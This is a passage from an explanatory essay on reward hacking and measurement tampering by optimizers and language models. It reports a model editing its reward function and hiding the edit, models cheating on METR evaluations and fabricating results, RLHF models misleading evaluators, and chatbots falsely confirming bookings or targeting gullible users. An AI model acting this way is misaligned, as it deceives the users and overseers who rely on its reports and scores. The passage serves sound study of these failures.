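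Whether Eurisko counts as evolutionary is debatable. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's article quotes Lenat as writing that the changes to the fleets were random at first. Eurisko then detected patterns, for example that more ships and more armour were better, and derived new heuristics whenever a fleet beat the previous one. The early stage had random variation and selection, like an evolutionary algorithm, but the later changes followed what Eurisko had already learned. Lenat also checked the program each morning, and sometimes removed errors and unpromising heuristics or added new ones.

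Eurisko was an optimizer, but stored knowledge guided its changes, which makes it closer to hybrid search than to GenProg. The story therefore adds little evidence that blind variation can produce tampering.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

A reinforcement learning case comes from NetHack, the dungeon game in which agents had collected points by killing monsters near the entrance. *Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) used Llama 2 70B, a language model, to give an agent a better measure of progress. The language model compared pairs of game messages, such as "You find a hidden door" and "It's solid stone", and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and added its output to the reward from the game.

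One of their tests was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent received 50 points for reaching her and nothing for partial progress. No earlier method had made meaningful headway without human demonstrations, but the new agent succeeded about 30% of the time. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, put the rate at 40%.)

Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and then killed and ate it. While a character hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as random other creatures. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually appeared as the Oracle. The success check used only the nearby character's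 displayed appearance, so it marked the task complete.

By the repair test, the fault was in the check. Hallucination worked as the game's makers intended, and standing next to the Oracle was the right goal. If the check had read the monster's true identity, the same behaviour would have earned no reward.

A faulty check isn't enough to make this tampering, though. The timer that ignored extra streams of work on a GPU was faulty too, but the programs that benefited from it had not changed it. One might say that the NetHack agent also left the checking code alone and just found a situation that the code handled badly.

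Unlike the program that evaded the timer, the NetHack agent changed a variable that the check relied on. As long as the character was sober, a monster that looked like the Oracle was the Oracle. Eating the mold made the character hallucinate, so this no longer held. Resetting the character's status to sober just before the check would remove the gain without any new code. The timer case had nothing to reset, because the program had only moved its work to where the timer didn't measure it. The NetHack case is therefore measurement tampering. In Everitt and colleagues' terms it is input tampering, because the hallucination had the same effect as the picture on the lens.

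Klissarov and colleagues repaired the task by counting success only if the character isn't hallucinating, then trained a new agent on it. The new agent still found the Oracle, though less often. This shows that their method could learn the intended task, but not how the old agent would have scored on the repaired task.

The loophole in the check was open to every agent that played this task, but few found it. Agents trained on the game's reward alone did not learn the trick. The language model's preferences alone encouraged sensible play, such as exploring and staying alive, and those survival skills made the trick possible. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each led to acceptable behaviour on their own produced the trick when combined. But when they reworded the prompt for Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the agent learned to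 go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

### Phantom items in Minecraft

Dharna and colleagues describe a related case in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate human players from online videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining particular items. Because of a glitch, a player could click on an item in the recipe book, close the inventory at the right moment, and the item would appear there without being crafted. The item was useless and the game didn't record a crafting event, but the reward function still counted it, and the agent learned to use the glitch to collect rewards.

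This case is harder to classify than the hallucination. The agent had put a false entry into the inventory that the reward function read, so removing the entry would remove the reward, which suggests tampering. But the entry came from a bug in the game, and fixing the bug would also remove the reward, which suggests a simulator exploit. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent used a bug in the simulated world to alter the measurement.

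Unlike the hallucination, the phantom items could hinder the agent. The agent can't make a wooden pickaxe with a phantom crafting table, and without a pickaxe it can't mine the materials for more valuable tools. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason the agent didn't even learn to make a pickaxe. A second model, which they had trained further on the first few minutes of human games, crafted real items instead. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent often reaches the later rewards, it loses more reward from the glitch than it gains.

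Optimizers gain the most from tampering when nothing later depends on the real result. The Oracle task ended as soon as the check registered success, so the NetHack agent never had to interact with the Oracle it had hallucinated.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

The NetHack and Minecraft agents tampered with environments that researchers had built for other purposes. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues created the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments for studying how agents go wrong. One of them, Tomato Watering, is designed to make tampering possible. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato appear to be watered. The program tracks an observed reward, which depends on how many tomatoes look watered to the agent, and a hidden reward, which depends on how many are really watered. The gap between the two rewards directly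 measures tampering, so researchers don't have to judge each case.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text so that language models could play them. They ran four models for 100 episodes each, with up to 50 moves per episode and no training on the task. The prompt included the grid and the available actions, but not the goal, the reward or the safety problem.

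| Model in Tomato Watering | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct gained nothing from the bucket and watered the most tomatoes. The other three models' observed rewards were higher than their hidden rewards, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as consistent with exploiting the observation channel.

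The gaps don't show that the models were trying to make the tomatoes look watered. Nobody had told them what the bucket did or what they would earn, so they may have stepped on it to see what would happen. Even GPT-5-mini earned only about a quarter of the possible observed reward, so it didn't make full use of the bucket. Results from another gridworld call for similar caution. In that one, a square marked I could shut the agent down, and a safe agent would not try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect.

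Withholding the goal from a model can also make a large difference. In Boat Race, a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22 when its prompt told it to complete laps. The missing instruction therefore explains a good part of that model's poor result, but not all of it, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without being given the goal.

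Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the gridworlds. In Boat Race, the trained models moved back and forth over a single rewarded square. The observed reward of the two largest rose to about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero. Before training, the models had done badly on both measures, with no such gap. Reinforcement learning thus reinforced a loophole in the objective that the models found early. The four gridworlds did not include Tomato Watering, so the experiment does not show whether training would reinforce use of the bucket in the same way.

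### From flattery to editing the reward

In the gridworlds, language models could tamper with what they saw. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of gaming would edit its reward function when given the opportunity, without having been trained to do so.

The researchers trained the model in a series of environments, which they called a curriculum, that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear finished. In the last, which the researchers used only for testing, the model had access to a version of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward.

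The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45 trials, it also altered a file to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, 100,000 trials would produce about 137 edits, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

Altering the checklist is input tampering, because it changes the information used for scoring but not the scoring rule. Editing the function is reward function tampering. The model went from one to the other even though they involve different files and code. No trial in the last environment affected the model's training, so this was also in-prompt gaming rather than a behaviour that reward had selected. Something more general than a particular trick must have carried over from the earlier environments.

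The researchers made this result easier to get by deliberately rewarding dishonest behaviour, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a hidden scratchpad in which to plan. They wrote that models in everyday use at the time probably had little awareness of their situation without such help, and they made no claim about how those models would behave in realistic settings. The experiment showed that this kind of generalization was possible in a model that is now more than two years old.

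Additional training to make the model harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it to stop flattering users, the mildest form of gaming, substantially reduced tampering, the most serious form. However, the model still tampered more often than the one that had never gone through the curriculum.

By 2025, researchers were studying the same problem in the training and use of leading models. OpenAI published a study of coding agents in March, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* in June. Anthropic followed in November with a study of reward hacking in production training. Çağatan and Zhao note that much of the evidence from leading models is limited because researchers usually discover the behaviour after training has finished. Because these models are expensive and proprietary, outsiders can't retrain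 them to find out what caused it.

### When cheating spoils a measurement of ability

Cheating can also make it hard for evaluators to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and required its own communications and legal team to approve METR's post before publication.

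METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports.

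To see how the scoring rule can have such a large effect, suppose a model honestly completes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks and passes another 20% by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the time horizon is above 16 hours. How far above depends on how the model does on longer tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, which is why METR considers estimates in that range unreliable.

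The choice of rule also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below it under one rule and far above it under the other. METR believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of the state of the art.

When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

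METR's definition of cheating is also broader than measurement tampering, since it includes exploiting loopholes. The result therefore shows how much gaming can distort an evaluation, but not how often the model tampered with the measurement. OpenAI observed similar behaviour in its own tests. According to R&D World, the company acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks.

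### Accidental and deliberate tampering

GenProg deleted its answer files through random edits, while Anthropic's model edited its reward function after writing out a plan. In both cases, a candidate could change something that its score depended on, the change raised the score, and restoring the original would have removed the gain. Putting the test files out of the optimizer's reach protects them from both random and planned edits.

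An optimizer may not need to understand that it is tampering. Everitt and colleagues deliberately avoid assumptions about how an agent comes to tamper. They allow that it may take advanced reasoning about causes, but quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension. The NetHack agent supports this view. It carried out a long, precise sequence of actions, from waiting for the mold to holding back when a monster attacked, but nothing about the experiment suggests that it had any concept of a success check. Training had reinforced actions that led to 50 points.

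Unlike GenProg, a language model can represent a test as a test. It has been trained on a lot of code and text about tests, so it can identify a test file in an unfamiliar project and work out which change would make the test pass. GenProg needed several generations of trial and error, and its discovery was specific to one set of files. The model in *Right in the Right Way* still learned to edit its test file by following the reward in training, but it could already identify a test file when that training began.

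Wang and colleagues argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and so to look for ways of satisfying the evaluator in new situations. Anthropic's result fits their account, because echoing someone's politics, ticking off a checklist and editing a reward function have no steps in common, but each satisfies an evaluator without doing the work. However, Anthropic's researchers had told the model that it was in training and let it plan in private, so they had supplied part of the distinction between evaluator and task themselves. The model also edited its reward function in only one trial in 730, which suggests that the strategy was far from firmly established.

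Researchers could separate the two kinds of tampering by moving the answer files to a new folder and renaming them. An evolved program that deletes particular files would then fail, and the evolutionary search would have to start again. A model that had learned to look for whatever determines its score would probably still find the files. A larger drop in tampering after the change would indicate that the behaviour depends more on a memorized action and less on a general concept of a test.

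Some cases involving language models are accidental. A coding agent might delete a test file while tidying a folder, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got its high safety score by misreading a square on a grid. A model's written reasoning can help distinguish accidents from deliberate tampering, as it did with Qwen, but a plausible explanation in a scratchpad doesn't prove what caused the action.

The distinction matters most once the designer tries to prevent tampering. Random edits that delete a file are unlikely to also change its permissions, find a backup copy and remove the entry from a log. An agent that represents these things as parts of one scoring system can tamper with each in turn. Anthropic's model hid its tampering in seven of 45 cases, although no environment had trained it to hide edits to its reward.

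## How are human raters, and models that stand in for them, exploited?

A candidate can get an undeserved score without write access if the judge is a person who can't see the whole result. The simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object didn't alter any files or sensors, but the person rating it saw the scene from only one viewpoint, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

A camera places a point at sideways distance X and depth Z at the image position

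$$u=c\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where c is a constant of the lens. Halving X and Z together leaves u unchanged, so a hand halfway between the camera and a ball appears in the same place as a hand around the ball. It looks twice as large, but that doesn't help a rater who doesn't know how large the hand should look.

The researchers added thick white lines as depth cues. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the lines dealt with the problem but gives no success rates from before or after the change.

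The hand came from a project on teaching goals through human judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the method. A rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model then learned to assign rewards to each moment so that a clip's total reward R predicted the rater's choices:

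$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

A clip with a predicted reward 2 points higher than another's has an estimated 88% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to raise its predicted reward while raters kept comparing new clips.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This makes the reward model tolerant of random slips, which favour the wrong clip as often as the right one. But a misleading camera angle pushes every rater towards the same mistake, so thousands more comparisons from the same camera would only have trained the reward model to predict that mistake more accurately.

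The method was attractive despite this weakness. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

### When the rater is right and the reward model is wrong

Another failure in the same project occurred even though the comparisons were accurate, because a program that knew the true score made them. For the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues tried training a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The clips being compared came from an agent that could barely play, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

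Let v(x) be the true value of a candidate, h(x) the rater's verdict and $r_\theta(x)$ the reward model's prediction of that verdict. The amount by which the predicted reward exceeds the true value then has two parts:

$$r_\theta(x)-v(x)=\underbrace{\bigl[r_\theta(x)-h(x)\bigr]}_{\text{reward model's error}}+\underbrace{\bigl[h(x)-v(x)\bigr]}_{\text{rater's error}}.$$

In Pong, the error was entirely the reward model's. With the hovering hand, the rater was wrong, and the reward model may have predicted the rater's judgement perfectly. An investigator can tell these errors apart by showing the finished behaviour to a rater. A rater who wanted the agent to win at Pong would reject the endless rallies, but a rater watching the hand through the same camera would approve of it again.

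The two errors also need different fixes. If raters keep comparing clips throughout training, as they did in the project's main experiments, they soon see and reject behaviour that exploits the reward model. But a rater's own error persists until the rater gets better information.

### Why quality rises and then falls

The reward model's error tends to grow with the amount of optimization, a problem known as reward over-optimization. Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, a high predicted reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the scores of these answers depend mostly on superficial features.

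Suppose raters value an answer of L hundred words at 2L − L²/4, so extra length helps up to 400 words and hurts after that. The developers collect ratings only for answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model learns the straight line L + 1, which is off by at most a quarter of a point in that range. Before training, answer lengths follow a normal distribution with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Training maximizes the predicted reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy keeps the same spread of lengths and moves the average to 2 + 0.25/β hundred words.

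| β | Average length | Predicted reward | Raters' average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 words | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 300 words | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.125 | 400 words | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 700 words | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.031 | 1,000 words | 11.0 | −5.1 |

Ratings improve at first because longer answers are better up to a point. They then fall while the predicted reward keeps rising, much as quality can fall in best-of-n sampling when n gets too large. A well-chosen β would stop training near the peak in ratings, but the developers can't find that peak from the predicted reward, so they need someone to rate the longer answers.

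Real reward models have had a similar flaw involving length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment with a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The language model trained with that reward model produced longer answers of lower quality.

Dharna and colleagues retell a more extreme case from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally over-optimized a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model steered every story it was prompted with towards a wedding party. Most of the transitions made sense, but at least once it ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that a weak reward model is much more confident that weddings are positive than that other happy events are,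 which would make a wedding the highest-scoring way to continue any story.

The reward model caused only part of the problem. A person judging just how positive a passage was might also rate a wedding highly, because the objective didn't require the story to stay on its subject. That omission is an objective loophole, while the reward model's error explains why the stories ended so consistently in weddings rather than reunions or births.

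Collecting fresh ratings may not be enough to prevent over-optimization. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and so stabilize their shared blind spots. This seems most likely when the human raters have the same blind spots, since their new ratings would repeat the old mistakes.

### Wrong answers that convince people

People can reject the bad answers that a reward model lets through if they notice them. Using two tasks with known solutions, Wen and colleagues tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithm problems.

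The team sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge the model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators from Upwork, a freelancing site, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

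Automated substitutes supplied the training reward in place of these people. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, Wen and colleagues imitated the evaluators with an automatic rule. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and people's was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

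| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They hadn't become careless. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

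Before training, the model's arguments were often easy to see through. One argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to test them instead of reading them. These programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

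The programming task shows how exploiting a stand-in for human raters can lead to exploiting the raters themselves. During training, the model exploited a loophole in its objective, which relied on two simple tests that don't cover the whole problem. People check programs in much the same way, so the model's programs misled them too.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on part of this evidence. They examined the code and found that, in the reading task, the reward models never received the passage and the language model in training received only the beginning of it. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

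A reward model without the passage is like a rater with only one camera. It can judge whether an argument sounds convincing, but not whether it is true. Chandna and colleagues gave both the reward model and the language model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

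The missing text is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again while still using Llama 3.1, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test the effect of either. The original study's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately not shown the passage, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

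The human evaluations still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model rewarded in training for sounding right. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, because developers would normally give the model the text it is asked about.

### Targeting the users who can be persuaded

Chatbot companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the risks of this with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings of its latest conversations.

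In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The false bookings are a clear example of rater exploitation, since a user would withdraw the thumbs-up after learning that there was no ticket. A second setting, in which the chatbot acted as a therapist, is harder to classify. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and rated the chatbot highly when they got it. They might have given the same rating even if they had known all the facts. If so, the fault is an objective loophole, because the rating measures how satisfied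 a user is now, while the developer also cares about what happens to the user later.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users easy to exploit. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice and to give almost everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the exploitable users weren't described as gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them.

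Suppose a harmful answer raises an exploitable user's rating by a and lowers anyone else's by b, and a fraction p of users are exploitable. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, the harmful answer pays only when

$$p\,a>(1-p)\,b.$$

If p is 2%, a must be more than 49 times b. A chatbot that can tell the users apart avoids the loss b, so any positive a is enough. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

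Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training. Those tests use general prompts, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this, with mixed results. They first mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really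 wanted to go to New York in such weather. Like the users, the filter was worse at recognizing subtle manipulation than outright lies.

When the researchers let the trained chatbot reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice.

The study's main weakness is that every "user" was a language model told how to react, so the chatbot exploited stand-ins for people. The study shows that training on this kind of feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show what share of real users would give such feedback.

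### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

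The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward can have this effect even if the original one stays just as accurate. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.5 points. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.25 points.

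OpenAI said the ratings may have combined with other changes in the update, including changes to memory and more recent data, to tip the model into sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial separately, according to the explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Similarly, the NetHack agent ate a hallucinogenic mold because of a combination of rewards that had seemed acceptable on their own.

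OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that testers were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after good results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the old and new versions. Like the new reward, these tests measured users' immediate reactions, so they were poorly suited to finding a flaw in that reward.

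In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user might give a thumbs-up after being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, then regret the rating when the business fails, which would be rater exploitation. But if the user wanted encouragement and would give the same rating knowing the plan was bad, the fault would lie in using the rating as the objective.

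The update is valuable evidence alongside the simulations because it involved real users and was not set up as an experiment. However, the diagnosis comes from the company itself and concerns a single update with several changes. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the earlier experiment reflects normal training on paid raters' judgements, but they accept that training on user feedback has led models in commercial use to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, also helped lead the study with simulated users.

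### People and models as judges of evolution

In interactive evolution, a person takes the place of the fitness function. The program shows the person several candidates, the person picks some, and the program creates variations on those. Christiano and colleagues cite as examples Picbreeder, a 2008 system for evolving pictures online, and a 2016 system for evolving ways to play Super Mario.

An evolved candidate could in principle mislead the person judging it, because selection favours whatever that person picks. But a person can judge far fewer candidates than a program can, so the search is less likely to come across a misleading one. In art, the score and the intended value are often the same, as when someone evolves a picture in order to have one they like.

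Testing interactive evolution on engineering design would help show how much each of these explanations matters. The goal there is a strong bridge, and a person can choose one that looks strong but is weak. If interactive evolution often produced such bridges but not misleading pictures, the small number of judgements could not be what protects people. If such bridges were also rare, the small number of judgements would be the more likely explanation.

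A reward model can make up for the shortage of human judgements. With one, the backflipping robot needed less than an hour of human rating for about 70 hours of simulated practice. But the optimizer can then exploit the reward model instead of the person.

An evolutionary search exploited a reward model in Rainbow Teaming, a project that Dharna and colleagues describe. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of varied candidates and mutates them, to look for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A prompt's fitness was the probability, according to the reward model, that the response was unsafe.

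The search found prompts that worked, but it also found some so unusual that the reward model misclassified safe responses to them as unsafe. These useless prompts filled the archive. A person reading the responses could have seen that they were safe, so the error came from the reward model rather than a human rater. As with the overlong answers, the search had moved beyond the examples on which the reward model was reliable.

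The team replaced the scores with a judge that compared candidates, which proved harder to fool. Samvelyan doesn't explain why, but it may be because some errors cancel in a comparison. If strange wording makes two responses look more dangerous by the same amount, their order stays the same.

A language model also misled another model in ACES, a system that Julien Pourcel and colleagues built to generate varied programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills needed to solve each one. A version of MAP-Elites stored the puzzles in an archive with a place for every combination of ten skills, which makes ACES a form of hybrid search. In one experiment, where the archive started with only three puzzles, the writing model began to list skills such as tree traversal in comments above its code, as if the puzzle required them, even when the code was a simple, unrelated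 script. The labelling model copied those skills into its labels, so the archive appeared to fill with varied, sophisticated puzzles.

Pourcel and colleagues solved this by showing the labelling model the code without its comments. The model did better with less information because the candidate's own comments had been misleading it, whereas the raters of the robot hand had needed more information to judge correctly.

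## What decides which mechanism an optimizer finds?

An optimizer can't select an exploit until some candidate contains it. If every new candidate has the same probability p of containing a given exploit, the chance that at least one of n candidates contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

Four factors set this chance. What a candidate can reach decides whether p is above zero. How the optimizer proposes candidates and what the proposer already knows about scoring decide how large p is. The fourth factor is n, the number of candidates the optimizer scores. Real searches build on earlier winners, so their proposals aren't independent, but the formula still shows how an exploit with a tiny p can be unlikely to appear in a short search and almost certain to appear in a long one.

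### What a candidate can reach

Some set-ups rule out a mechanism. A candidate can't tamper with its measurement if it has no write access, and it can't exploit a rater if no person or reward model judges it. Objective loopholes are harder to exclude, because any scored candidate can benefit from whatever the objective omits.

In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) varied a candidate's reach while keeping the language model and test data the same. They looked for better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that has to discard old objects to make room for new ones. In a 50-round hybrid search, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rules as code for a cache simulator. The search favoured rules with a high hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can serve.

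Each rule stored metadata about every object in the cache and declared how much space the metadata took. Several rules, including the best one, declared 16 bytes per object but used as many as 40. The simulator used the declared figure to decide whether another object would fit. With 40 bytes of metadata per object, a million-byte cache should hold about 7,140 objects of 100 bytes, but the simulator would admit about 8,620 because it would count only 16 bytes of metadata for each. With 4,000-byte objects, the same false figure would let in only 0.6% more objects.

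This case is borderline, but it fits measurement tampering better than a simulator exploit. Although the simulated cache held more than a real one could, as in a simulator exploit, the simulator's code was correct and the false number came from the candidate. The tampering could have been accidental. A model might add a field to its notes and forget to update the declared size, which is an ordinary programming mistake, and the search would keep the mistake because it raises the hit rate.

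Dwivedula and colleagues then limited the model's code to choosing which object to discard from eight picked by a fixed rule. This code had no contact with the simulator's bookkeeping, and the false declarations disappeared, along with most of the benefit. The best rule of this type cut misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with discarding the oldest object, but the standard method of discarding the least recently used object already cut them by 0.04% to 7.53%. As a compromise, their final system has the model write the decision rule in a restricted language while trusted code keeps the records.

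Making the scoring code read-only doesn't always remove write access. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's hybrid search system, can't modify the evaluation function that its users supply. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. One of them reported that it had written a program with its own type of list, whose "length" was no longer the number of items.

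A Python program can define a new kind of list with its own code for returning its length. An evaluator that requests the length of such a list runs the candidate's code as part of the measurement, so a list of three points could return a length of 600. This is measurement tampering even though no file has changed. It would stop working if the evaluator copied the items into an ordinary list and counted them there.

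### How many candidates the optimizer scores

A long search finds higher scores partly because it has more chances to find errors in the candidate's favour. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's true quality q and an error e, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

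Half the expected gain from picking the top scorer is therefore error, whatever the number of candidates. The best of 100 scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. The standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41, because it combines two sources of variation. Going from 100 candidates to a million not quite doubles the winner's lead over the average, and the winner's true quality keeps rising, on average, along with its score.

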